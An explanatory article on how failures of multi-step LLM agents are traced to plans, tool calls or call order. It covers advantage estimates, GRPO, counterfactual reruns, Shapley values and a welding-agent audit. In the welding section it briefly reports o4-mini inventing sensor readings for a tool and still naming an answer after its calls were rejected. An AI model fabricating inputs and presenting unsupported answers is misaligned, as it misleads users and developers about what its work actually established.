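# Credit Assignment in Multi-Step LLM Agents: Tracing a Failure to the Plan or to a Tool Call

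## How an agent's work is divided into steps and rewarded

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many decisions produced a result. When a chess player loses after forty moves, for example, the result alone does not show which move lost the game. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) present the same problem. An agent may search files, query a database and run code for dozens of steps before anyone checks its work, and the check often shows only whether it succeeded. Developers need to know which steps to encourage when they train an agent and what went wrong when they repair one, in particular whether the agent had a bad plan or carried out a good one badly.

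### The agent loop

An LLM by itself only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of tools. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer, which Bolin notes can come after hundreds of calls.

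The model gets all its new information during the task from the results of its tool calls. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sensor data from ultrasonic welding. It uses "orchestration" to mean the model's own contribution: choosing which tools to call, on which items and in what order, when to stop, and how to combine the returned values.

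A step is one pass through the loop, consisting of one model output and the tool result or message that follows it. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a step the same way and also calls it a turn. Bolin uses "turn" for the whole cycle from the user's request to the final answer, so the word can cover one tool call or three hundred, depending on the writer. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including the model's outputs, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms and distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the attempt ends. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

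### Why the reward usually comes at the end

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a higher reward. In principle, an agent can receive a reward at any step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey by Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), defines the reward as a task reward on completion, a smaller reward for progress at a particular step, and zero otherwise. Many training set-ups omit the progress reward. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), for instance, uses a single score for task completion, given at the end of the attempt. Such an outcome reward is usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

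This is largely because a program can easily check the final result. It can run a test suite on finished code, look for the reservation in the database, or compare a number with the right answer. Judging a step in the middle is much harder. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods for LLMs, Zhang (2026) points out that the value of a search query depends on what the search returns, and the value of clicking a link depends on where it leads.

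A developer could instead write down the correct sequence of calls and mark each departure from it. Anthropic found this too rigid because agents regularly reach the goal by valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. Its guide advises grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, but recommends partial credit where a task has several components. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund should score higher than one that fails immediately. Partial credit narrows the search to the refund, though any of several earlier steps may still be at fault.

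### Plan errors, call errors and order errors

Suppose an agent has to report the balance after three years on a deposit of 10,000 with yearly compounding. It has one tool that loads a customer's account, one that reads the interest rate of whichever account is loaded, and one that does arithmetic. A good attempt takes five steps: the agent chooses a formula, loads the account, reads the rate, calculates the balance and answers. The customer's account pays 5%, but the account still loaded from the previous job pays 4%. Four attempts go as follows.

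| Trajectory | Formula | Order of calls | Rate read | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compound interest | Load, then read | 5% | 11,576.25 | 1 |
| B | Simple interest | Load, then read | 5% | 11,500.00 | 0 |
| C | Compound interest | Read, then load | 4% | 11,248.64 | 0 |
| D | Simple interest | Read, then load | 4% | 11,200.00 | 0 |

Trajectory B contains a plan error, which is a wrong choice of method, formula, goal or subtask that correct tool calls cannot repair. B uses simple interest, which adds 500 each year and pays no interest on earlier interest, so its answer is 76.25 too low even though every tool call is correct.

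Trajectory C uses the right formula but has an order error, meaning it makes its calls in the wrong sequence. Each call is valid and no error message appears, but the result is wrong because someone else's account is loaded when the tool reads the rate. Trajectory D combines C's order error with B's plan error.

None of the four contains a call error, which is a single call that uses the wrong tool or the wrong arguments. The agent would make one if it loaded customer 118 when the request was about customer 181, or gave the calculator a rate of 0.5 instead of 0.05.

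The arithmetic in B's calculation is correct, and the result is wrong only because the formula it was given was wrong. An inherited error is a step that goes wrong only because it relies on an earlier mistake that the agent cannot yet see. The calculation in C is also an inherited error, caused by the 4% rate. Someone checking B's intermediate numbers against the correct ones would first notice a problem at the calculator, three steps after the mistake.

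Ajenifujah and colleagues encountered nearly the same fault as Trajectory C's in practice. Their agents answered questions about batches of welds, such as which weld in a list was the first made with a tool no longer in new condition. The functions that read a weld's data act on whichever weld the agent loaded last. The team replayed 72 attempts, of which 15 had failed. In nine of the failures, the agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini, had issued eight load calls in a row before reading anything. Its readings therefore described only the last weld, and it named the first weld on the list. Preventing the model from requesting several calls at once raised GPT-4.1 from 25 correct answers out of 60 to 60 out of 60, so it could evidently do the task and had failed because it batched the loads.

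The team had no category for this fault. They sorted failures into incomplete coverage (the agent never obtained a value it needed), aggregation (it had the values but misapplied the rule) and tool use (it formed an invalid call). They classified five of the nine load-everything-first failures as incomplete coverage and the other four as aggregation.

Other researchers count order errors separately. *Beyond APIs* (2026), which tests how models that process images plan the use of physical tools, distinguishes plans with the right tools in the wrong order from plans in which an unsuitable tool replaces a necessary one. Half of the out-of-order failures came from misreading the instruction, so an order error can result from a planning error. Because studies differ on whether order errors count as planning or tool-use errors, their percentages of "planning failures" may not be comparable.

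The label matters because B and C need different repairs. Better instructions about interest would help B but not C. A developer could fix C without changing the model, by making the tool require every rate request to specify the account.

### Credit before language models

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky (1961) described what is still called the credit assignment problem. A program that plays chess or checkers makes a vast number of internal decisions and then wins or loses. If a game involves a million decisions, one option is to give each a millionth of the credit. Minsky thought this would work only if the decisions were sufficiently independent of one another, and that machines with such independent decisions were correspondingly weak at solving problems.

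Minsky used a program-writing machine by Friedberg as a cautionary example. The machine generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after each success made the individual instructions more likely to reappear in the same positions. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky attributed this to crediting instructions individually. He argued that they work in functional groups, so credit for a working program has to go to the groups.

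More promising was Samuel's checkers program, which compared its quick evaluation of a position with the evaluation it reached after looking several moves ahead. The difference gave it something to learn from at every move, long before the game ended. Reinforcement learning later built much of its credit assignment on estimates of this kind. A value function, written V(s), gives the reward to expect from a situation s if the agent carries on as it normally does. Q(s, a) is the corresponding expectation once the agent has taken action a in that situation. The advantage of the action is the difference:

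A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Positive advantage means that the action did better than the agent's usual behaviour at that point, and training makes such actions more likely.

The deposit example shows how this divides credit for an outcome among the steps. Assume the agent picks the compound formula half the time, loads the account before reading the rate half the time regardless of the formula, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of success starts at 0.25. Choosing the compound formula raises that to 0.5, for an advantage of +0.25. Loading the account before reading the rate then raises it to 1, for an advantage of +0.50. The remaining steps don't change the chance of success, so their advantage is zero.

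In trajectory C, the agent gains 0.25 by choosing the right formula and loses 0.50 by reading the rate too early, so both steps get the credit they should. The result for trajectory D is less intuitive. The agent loses 0.25 for choosing the wrong formula but nothing for the order error, because once the formula was wrong, no order of calls could have produced the right answer. A value function measures how a step changes this particular agent's prospects, so even an obvious mistake gets no penalty if the agent was already certain to fail.

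A related idea is return decomposition, for which Zhang's main example is RUDDER (2019). RUDDER trains a model to predict the final reward from the trajectory so far and credits each step with the change in the prediction. If the predictions were perfect, the credits in the deposit example would match those from the value function. Both approaches depend on estimates learned from data, and learning them turned out to take a lot of resources for LLMs.

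### One number for every step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard reinforcement learning method for LLMs, trains a value function alongside the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, gives two objections to this. The value function is typically another model of about the same size, which adds to the memory and computation needed for training. It is also hard to make the value function accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word), because usually only the last token of an answer receives a score.

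*DeepSeekMath* therefore introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward serves as the baseline. For attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of the attempt gets this same value. For agents, as Fan and colleagues write it out, so does every step of the trajectory.

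Trajectories A to D form a group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, and their standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, or about 0.433. A's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and the other three each get −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO's exact advantages depend on how one computes the standard deviation. Here, dividing by three instead of four under the root would give +1.5 and −0.5. The table compares GRPO's advantages with those from the value function.

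| Trajectory | Value function: choosing the formula | Value function: loading or reading first | Value function: later steps | Sum over steps | GRPO: every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | +0.50 | 0 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| B | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | +0.25 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The sums equal each reward minus the group mean, which is the numerator of GRPO's fraction. The value function splits this difference among the steps, while GRPO rescales it and gives the full result to every step. Under GRPO, the agent in B therefore gets −0.58 each for loading the right account and reading the right rate, although the same two calls get +1.73 each in A. The correct choice of formula in C also gets −0.58.

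Training can still favour the right choice, because the pushes from different trajectories add up. A and C both chose the compound formula, for a total of +1.15, and B and D chose simple interest, for a total of −1.15 (ignoring how an implementation weights long and short attempts). Training on this group would therefore favour the right formula. But after choosing the wrong formula, B loaded the account first and D read the rate first, and both get −0.58, so nothing in the group favours the correct order in that situation. The example is also unusually tidy, with one trajectory for each combination of choices, and how well GRPO trains real agents has to be tested by experiment.

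Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes. A single success among eight attempts gets about +2.65, compared with +1.73 for one among four and +1 for each success when half the group succeeds. If every attempt fails, the rewards all equal their mean and the group provides no information about the task. This is common early in training. When Fan and colleagues trained a small model, all attempts failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

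### One long answer and a long trajectory

GRPO came out of work on mathematics, where the model writes one answer and stops. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers for each question and capped each at 1,024 tokens. Zhang now puts answers to competition problems at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more, but each is still a single output. Agents on ALFWorld and WebShop take 5 to 20 steps. For SWE-bench, where agents repair real software, Zhang gives 20 to more than 100 steps and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. For OSWorld, where agents operate a desktop computer, the figures are 50 to 100 steps and up to a million tokens. If the whole run gets a single reward, a wrong call at the third step gets the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it.

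Agent tasks differ from single answers in more than length. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* describes training on single answers as a one-step decision problem in which the model receives a prompt and responds, and then the episode ends. An agent's actions change its environment, which it can only partly observe. The agent in C, for example, could not see which account was loaded. Zhang argues that credit assignment should therefore distinguish bad decisions from reasonable decisions made with missing information, and both from steps taken to gather information. Zhang thinks most current methods do not make these distinctions.

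An agent's steps also differ in type. Zhang lists planning, selecting a tool, setting its arguments, recovering from errors and routine bookkeeping. Choosing the wrong tool at a critical moment can ruin the attempt, while clumsy formatting may have no effect. An agent's steps are harder to experiment on than the steps of a written proof. A researcher can give a model a half-written proof and sample other endings. Doing the same with an agent halfway through a repair requires restoring the files, databases and web pages to their earlier state, and some of them will have changed in the meantime.

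### Credit for training and credit for diagnosis

Researchers use "credit assignment" for two different tasks. In training, the method has to score every step of a great many trajectories, including the successful ones. Training can tolerate some scoring mistakes. If a correct step gets a negative score in one group of trajectories and positive scores in several others, the model may still learn to take it.

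In diagnosis, a developer has one failed trajectory and wants to know what to fix. They can't average over many attempts, and a wrong diagnosis can lead them to repair a calculator that already works. The record of the attempt therefore matters more than its score. Ajenifujah and colleagues could trace all 15 failures in their audit because they had logged every call and the value it returned.

Sometimes an attempt is marked as a failure because the grader is wrong. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts partly to find out whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. Among other problems, the benchmark's grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After researchers fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. A training method that relied on the original grader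 would have discouraged every step of those rejected attempts.

Many studies of failed trajectories look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In B that is the choice of formula, and in C it is reading the rate before loading the account. D has no decisive error, because correcting only its formula turns it into C, correcting only the order of its calls turns it into B, and all three receive a reward of 0. This raises the question of whether a single cause can always be identified.

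## Theory: what an outcome reveals about a single step

Whether a failure has a single cause depends on how we define a step's contribution to an outcome. The usual definition compares what followed the step with what would have followed if the agent had done something else. An agent's log records only what followed the step it took.

### Credit as a comparison

Zhang treats the credit of a step as a causal contrast between two actions:

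credit(a, compared with a′) = E[R | s, a, π] − E[R | s, a′, π]

Here s is the full state just before the step, a is the action the agent took, a′ is a specified alternative, and R is the reward. The policy π makes the remaining decisions and is normally the same agent. E is the average over everything left to chance, such as the model's sampling and random tool failures. Both branches start from s and continue under π, so they differ only in the action.

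The credit a step receives depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the deposit task, suppose the agent has chosen compound interest and the previous customer's account is still active. If the agent now reads the rate, it is certain to fail.

| Alternative to reading the rate now | Chance of success after the alternative | Credit for reading the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Load the right account | 1 | −1 |
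| Let the agent choose again | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Answer at once without a rate | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is the advantage used in reinforcement learning, but a developer repairing one run will usually care more about the first row.

A step's credit also depends on the continuation policy. Suppose the agent checks which account is active before it answers, and in half of its runs it notices the mistake and starts over correctly. Reading the rate too early then lowers the expected outcome by only 0.5 compared with loading the account. Zhang makes the same point about C3, a training method that replaces one turn with a default action and has an LLM estimate how the attempt would have gone. Changing the default action or the model that continues the attempt changes the quantity that C3 estimates.

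### Two propositions and a hidden coin

Zhang's first proposition assumes that an experimenter can restore the full state before a step. The experimenter runs action a in one copy of that state and a′ in another, lets the same policy finish both, and subtracts one reward from the other. This difference is an unbiased estimate of the credit, meaning its average over many repetitions equals the true value.

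A single pair of runs is weak evidence, however, because with pass-or-fail rewards the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. If one action succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, the difference between independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.7. It takes about 200 pairs to bring the standard error of the average difference down to 0.05, half the size of the effect. Using the same random draws in both branches can reduce the number of pairs needed without changing the expected difference.

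According to the second proposition, someone who has only the text, the action and the outcome may be unable to tell even whether the credit is positive or negative. The counterexample uses a hidden coin flip, and a version with pass-or-fail rewards goes as follows.

A fair coin decides whether each task is easy or hard. The log does not record the difficulty, but the agent sees a hint of it, perhaps in a status banner that the logging software omits. The agent uses tool A on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and tool B on the rest.

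| | Success with tool A | Success with tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80% | 90% |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 20% |
| All tasks, as they appear in the log | 73% | 27% |

Tool B is better on both kinds of task, so the credit for choosing A over B is −0.10. In the log, A looks far better because the agent mostly used it on easy tasks. In a second world where the coin has no effect, A succeeds 73% of the time, and B succeeds 27% of the time, the log would be identical, but the credit would be +0.46. We couldn't distinguish the two worlds by collecting more logs of this kind, but we could by running both tools from the same restored state.

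This particular problem does not arise if the log contains everything the model read. The model's choice then depends only on that text and on random sampling, so it carries no information about the coin beyond what is in the log. Comparing many runs from the same prompt gives the right average credit.

The average credit may still not match the credit in any actual run. In the deposit task, reading the rate first does no harm if the previous job left the right account active. If this happens in half of all jobs, the average credit for reading first rather than loading first is −0.5 when the formula is right, but the credit in each job is either 0 or −1.

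Zhang derives four tiers of evidence from the two propositions.

| Tier | Source of the alternative outcome | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Restored-interventional | An actual rerun from the restored state | The restoration includes everything that affects the result |
| Observational-causal | Recorded runs in which the agent acted differently | No unrecorded factor affected both action and result, and the log has both actions in comparable situations |
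| Model-relative counterfactual | A model's account of what would have happened | The model predicts the environment correctly |
| Predictive or proxy | None; a score that tends to go with success | The score keeps tracking success |

In Zhang's view, methods at any tier can be useful as long as researchers claim no more than their tier supports. It is easy to claim too much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give the example of AgentLocate, a method for finding the step that broke a system. AgentLocate defines that step counterfactually, but its LLM judge only reasons about the log without running the alternative, so its verdicts belong in the third tier at best.

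### Why a transcript is not a saved state

Resuming a run by giving the model the transcript up to a certain step restores what the model had read, but not the files, databases and sessions that the tools act on. If someone resumes trajectory C this way a day later, the next rate request will return the rate of whichever account is active by then. If an LLM simulates the tool instead, it will return a plausible rate that may not be the real one.

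Proper snapshots can also miss part of an environment's state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools fail at random, and ran a fixed sequence of correct actions. Five copies of each snapshot always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position of the random-number generator that decided when tools failed, and saving it removed every divergence.

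This omission does not change the expected difference in reward if the new random draws follow the same distribution as the old ones. It does matter when the question is what would have happened in that particular run. Restoring the wrong account is more serious because it changes the expected result.

Even the model's own state changes slightly when its text is fed back as a new prompt. The software stores intermediate results as the model writes. With a new prompt, it recomputes them, and doing the arithmetic in a different order produces tiny rounding differences. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured the effect on school mathematics problems. It estimated the credit of single tokens at points where the model had nearly chosen another token, by sampling continuations from both tokens.

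Credit estimates from re-fed text and from the stored state differed in sign (positive, negative or zero) in 34% to 49% of cases. Repeating the measurement from the stored state already produced 9% to 23% disagreement, so re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of the changes were between zero and a non-zero value, and they roughly cancelled out on average. Matteson concludes that re-feeding is largely safe for methods that average over many tokens, but not for those that pick out individual "critical" tokens. The disagreement vanished in the one configuration tested with software that fixes the order of the arithmetic. No comparable fix exists for a web page that has changed since the first run.

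### Two errors, one failure

Even if restoration is perfect, testing one correction at a time does not reveal why trajectory D failed. Its formula and its order of calls are both wrong, and correcting only one of them, with everything else as recorded, leaves the answer wrong. The tests therefore find no effect for either error, although nothing else in the trajectory could explain the failure.

The result changes if the agent can make its later decisions again. After a corrected formula, it will load the account first in half of the reruns and succeed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses this kind of rerun and describes a complication with it. Because the agent retakes one step and then continues to the end, every later step also gets a second chance. The table shows the success rates these reruns would give in the deposit task if the agent began with a line acknowledging the request.

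| Step the agent takes again | Success when rerunning C | Success when rerunning D |
|---|---|---|
| Opening line | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Choice of formula | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loading or reading first | 0.5 | 0 |
| Calculation | 0 | 0 |

The opening line seems to matter as much as the formula only because repeating it also repeats the decisions that do matter. To fix this, Shah selects the latest step at which trying again still makes a statistically clear difference. This correctly selects the order of calls in C, and it selects the formula in D. But if a developer then fixes the formula in D, half of the reruns will still fail.

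The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides the responsibility instead. Start with a trajectory that has neither error and put the errors in one at a time, charging each with the change it makes. If the formula error goes in first, it turns success into failure and takes the whole charge, and the order error adds nothing. If the order error goes in first, the charges are reversed. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders, so each error gets one half. (The value function in the previous section in effect uses only the order in which the steps occurred, which is why it charged D's whole loss to the formula.)

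For n steps or errors, the share of number i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the chance of failure when exactly the errors in S are present. Zhang lists three attractive properties: the shares add up to the total effect, equal contributors get equal shares, and a step that never makes a difference gets nothing. No other formula has these three properties and also meets a fourth condition, that when two games are added together, each step's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

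The drawback is the number of sets, which grows exponentially. Two errors have 4 sets, twenty steps have 1,048,576, and a hundred steps have more than 10³⁰. Because agents behave randomly, each set also needs several reruns. Shah therefore samples a limited number of orders. Even so, with 100 orders of 20 steps and ten reruns for each set, explaining one failure takes 21,000 reruns.

Shah tested the estimator on an artificial three-step process that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. The total effect to be shared among the steps was 0.91, because a fresh attempt at both steps still fails 9% of the time. The estimated shares were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, close to the exact values of 0.455, 0.455 and 0, which confirms the arithmetic. The method is harder to apply to real agents because it has to combine recorded late actions with new early ones, and a recorded instruction to edit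 a file makes little sense if the new early steps never created the file.

### Degrees of responsibility

Two errors can have equal Shapley values whether a repair must correct only one of them or both. Suppose an agent enters the wrong customer number and then skips a confirmation screen that would have caught it. Correcting either mistake would have saved the run, whereas D needs both corrections. In both cases, each error has a Shapley value of one half.

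In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern count an event as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after certain other facts were changed, even if removing the event alone would have changed nothing. Further conditions rule out changes that create a spurious dependence. If k is the smallest number of changes needed, the event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other votes have to change before any one vote becomes critical, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner is already critical, so each of those six voters has a responsibility of 1. These responsibilities don't have to add up to 1.

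| How the two errors combine | Effect of correcting each one alone | Shapley values | Degrees of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough for failure, as in D | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Failure requires both | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ | 1 and 1 |

A degree of ½ means that fixing this error will work only together with one other fix. But calculating the degree requires knowing how the errors combine, and a single log may not show that. Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Of Errors and Echoes* that a failed run with two errors fits both rows of the table equally well. Their training method, ECHO, therefore uses equal shares as a neutral convention.

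The choice of causal model affects which events count as causes, even when the facts are not in dispute. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. If the model records only who threw, both throws are causes of the breakage, but if it also records whose rock hit, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Her degree of responsibility is then 1, or ½ if we exclude the case where Billy throws and misses.

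An agent can get into the same position by choosing a wrong formula and then running out of permitted calls before using it. The call limit ended the run, but raising it would not have produced a right answer. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) refines the account by considering which circumstances are normal. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) compares several definitions of cause in simulations where multiple decision makers each saw only part of the situation. What counted as a cause, and so how much responsibility each decision maker received, depended on the definition.

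Chockler and Halpern also separate responsibility from blame, which they define as the expected degree of responsibility given what the person believed before acting. In their example, one rifle in a firing squad of ten has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

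In trajectory C, reading the rate too early has responsibility 1. If the agent had reason to think there was a 20% chance that the wrong account was active, its degree of blame is 0.2. One can also calculate blame from what the agent should have known, as a court might with a doctor who never checked a patient's blood pressure. A clear warning in the tool's documentation would raise the agent's degree of blame in C.

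### Whether "the" decisive error exists

*DCFA* (2026) argues for searching for the decisive error, the earliest one whose correction could reverse the failure, because this search finds the most useful point to repair. The argument is good when applied to a trajectory like B, which contains only one error.

The wrong customer number and the skipped confirmation both meet the condition, and the word "earliest" selects the customer number. A developer might reasonably prefer to enforce the confirmation, which would catch other mistakes too. *DeFA* (2026) instead breaks ties by having an LLM compare how directly each step explains the failure and how strong the evidence is. Both procedures produce a single answer only because of the tie-break.

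In D, no step qualifies if the rest of the trajectory stays as recorded. If the agent continues freely after the correction, correcting the formula reverses the failure half the time, but the definition doesn't say how often a correction must work for the step to qualify. A more informative answer for D would be the smallest set of corrections that together produce success, which here means correcting both errors.

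### How noise grows with the number of steps

Thousands of reruns for each step are impractical during training, so methods such as GRPO use only the outcome and rely on averaging. How well this works depends on how much noise the other steps add.

After each trajectory, training adjusts the model towards or away from every action in it, in proportion to the action's advantage. Suppose the agent sometimes writes "Loading the account" and sometimes "Opening the account", with no effect on the result. A perfect value function gives both phrases an advantage of zero, but GRPO rewards either phrase when the trajectory succeeds and penalises it when the trajectory fails. These adjustments cancel out over many trajectories, but not within a single batch. If T such steps contribute independently, the variance of their total grows in proportion to T and its standard deviation in proportion to √T.

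Zhang's survey states that with 100 turns and a pass-or-fail reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. The variance formula given in support implies a ratio 10 times worse if the useful signal stays the same, because a 100-fold increase in variance is a 10-fold increase in the standard deviation of the noise. Averaging away the extra noise would take 100 times as many trajectories. Elsewhere the survey says that length alone does not determine a universal multiplier, since the variance also depends on the baseline, the mix of trajectories and how the adjustments at different steps are correlated.

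Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, work out when the square-root rule holds. They call a step routine if the agent's choice of action there does not change the distribution of rewards, and critical otherwise. The decision density ρ is the share of steps that are critical. When routine steps are added to a fixed set of critical ones, the advantage of step-by-step credit over GRPO-style credit, measured in signal-to-noise ratio, grows in proportion to 1/√ρ. With 2 critical steps in 100, the advantage is about 7 times as large as in a task where every step is critical.

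The result assumes that the agent still varies its behaviour at routine steps, because a step at which it always does the same thing adds no noise. It also assumes that the attempts in a group do not all get the same reward and that the value function is accurate. If the value function's errors add variance σ², the factor becomes proportional to 1/√(ρ + σ²). With ρ = 0.02, raising σ² from 0 to 0.1 lowers the factor from about 7 to about 3. Systematic errors in the value function can even push training in the wrong direction.

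Pernot and Retault tested the rule with a small model in an artificial maze of doors, where they could set ρ exactly. Step-by-step credit had 2.3 times the signal-to-noise ratio of GRPO-style credit when every step was critical and 17.4 times when one in 51 was, an increase close to the predicted factor of √51. The effect on learning was much smaller. GRPO-style training needed about as many updates as step-by-step training when every step was critical, and about 2.1 times as many when one in 51 was. They did not test LLM agents, and the decision density of real agent tasks remains unmeasured.

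Longer attempts can also do harm through the baseline. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poorly chosen baseline adds variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the best one, which is roughly the agent's current chance of success. GRPO uses the group's average reward at every step, although the chance of success changes during the attempt. In the deposit task, the average is 0.25. Once the agent has chosen the wrong formula, every continuation gets a reward of 0. Without a baseline, the later steps would cause no adjustment, but subtracting 0.25 gives each of them a penalty that carries no information. In a search task, Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between the group average and the current chance of success could grow as they allowed more turns.

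*SocialRL* (2026), which analyses training on conversations, finds that even with a value function, PPO's variance grows with the number of turns if each turn keeps some variance of its own. GRPO has additional variance from the baseline mismatch, but its disadvantage relative to PPO can grow, stay the same or shrink as turns are added. In Pernot and Retault's analysis, by contrast, the variance with a perfect value function stays bounded because all the added steps are routine.

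Older work on reinforcement learning gives other growth rates. *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019) reports that the variance of REINFORCE, the simple method GRPO builds on, grows polynomially with trajectory length. A later estimator avoids this growth by ignoring rewards that came before an action. This does not help an agent rewarded only at the end, because it has no earlier rewards to ignore.

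Jiang and colleagues go further and write that the variance of the final result can grow exponentially. This cannot hold for a single reward of 0 or 1, whose variance never exceeds 0.25. *Trajectory-wise Control Variates for Variance Reduction in Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) makes the exponential claim only for the worst case, and attributes it to the difficulty of reaching situations from which the agent could learn. If success requires the right choice at each of ten steps and the agent makes it half the time, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds, and with twenty steps about one in a million does. Nearly every group of eight attempts would then contain only failures, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

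## Experiments that isolate tool order, tool calls and plans

Researchers can build a task in which only one kind of mistake is possible, or run the same task twice and change one thing between runs. Either way, they can avoid having to infer the cause of a failure from a log.

### The welding study

The welding study by Ajenifujah and colleagues, at the University of Michigan and General Motors, took the first approach. The tools that read the last-loaded weld use classifiers to estimate the condition of the welding tool and the metal surface from sensor signals. The surface classifier is only 57% accurate in the team's hardest test, but its errors can't affect the grades because the team computed each correct answer by applying a fixed rule to the same classifiers' outputs. A wrong answer can therefore only come from how the agent chose its calls or combined the results.

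In July 2026 the team put six questions about batches of welds to six models, three times each. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each scored 18 out of 18, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17, GPT-4.1-mini scored 12 and GPT-4.1 scored 7. All six models had perfect scores on questions about a single weld, so they could make the individual calls.

The team then repeated four of the questions and logged every returned value. This is the audit of 72 attempts in which nine of the 15 failures began with eight loads in a row. Ten of the failures came from incomplete coverage, four from aggregation errors and one from tool use. In the tool-use failure, o4-mini passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no arguments. The tool rejected seven of the eight calls with an error message, but o4-mini still named a weld.

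In all three attempts at the question about the first weld made with a tool no longer in new condition, GPT-4.1 loaded all eight welds before reading any of them. It had used only 9 of its 60 permitted calls.

This error could lie in the plan, the order of the calls or the interface. Loading every weld before reading any is a reasonable plan for tools that keep all the welds in memory, but it can't work with these tools, which don't. GPT-4.1 probably wasn't following a fixed plan to load everything first, though. When the team disabled parallel calls in October, the model could still have loaded all eight welds first, one per turn, and failed as before, but it got all 60 answers right.

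"Order error" fits better, but not perfectly, because rearranging the agent's nine calls would not have been enough. The right answer was the fourth weld on the list, so the agent had to read at least four welds, and it had read only one.

The interface clearly contributed, since the mistake would be impossible if every reading had to name its weld. The team is still testing tools that require this. But the Claude models had no failures with the existing tools in the main test. Changing either the model or the call setting was enough to prevent the failure, so a developer can change whichever is easier. This resembles the earlier case of the wrong customer number and the skipped confirmation. The follow-up covered only GPT-4.1. The new setting also let the model see each result before choosing its next call, so we don't know which of the two changes helped.

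Agents may also misuse tools because documentation explains how to call a tool but rarely shows what it returns. In *Lightweight Tool Probing*, Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that tries to read a file by name when the tool needs a handle, which only the "open" tool supplies. They let a model try out its tools in a sandbox before any task, then showed it up to three recorded responses at each step. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate on 800 multi-turn tasks from 41.75% to 49.75%, with the same model, tools and tasks. In the tasks that succeeded only with the recorded responses, more of the required calls had valid arguments, so knowing what tools return prevents call errors as well as order errors.

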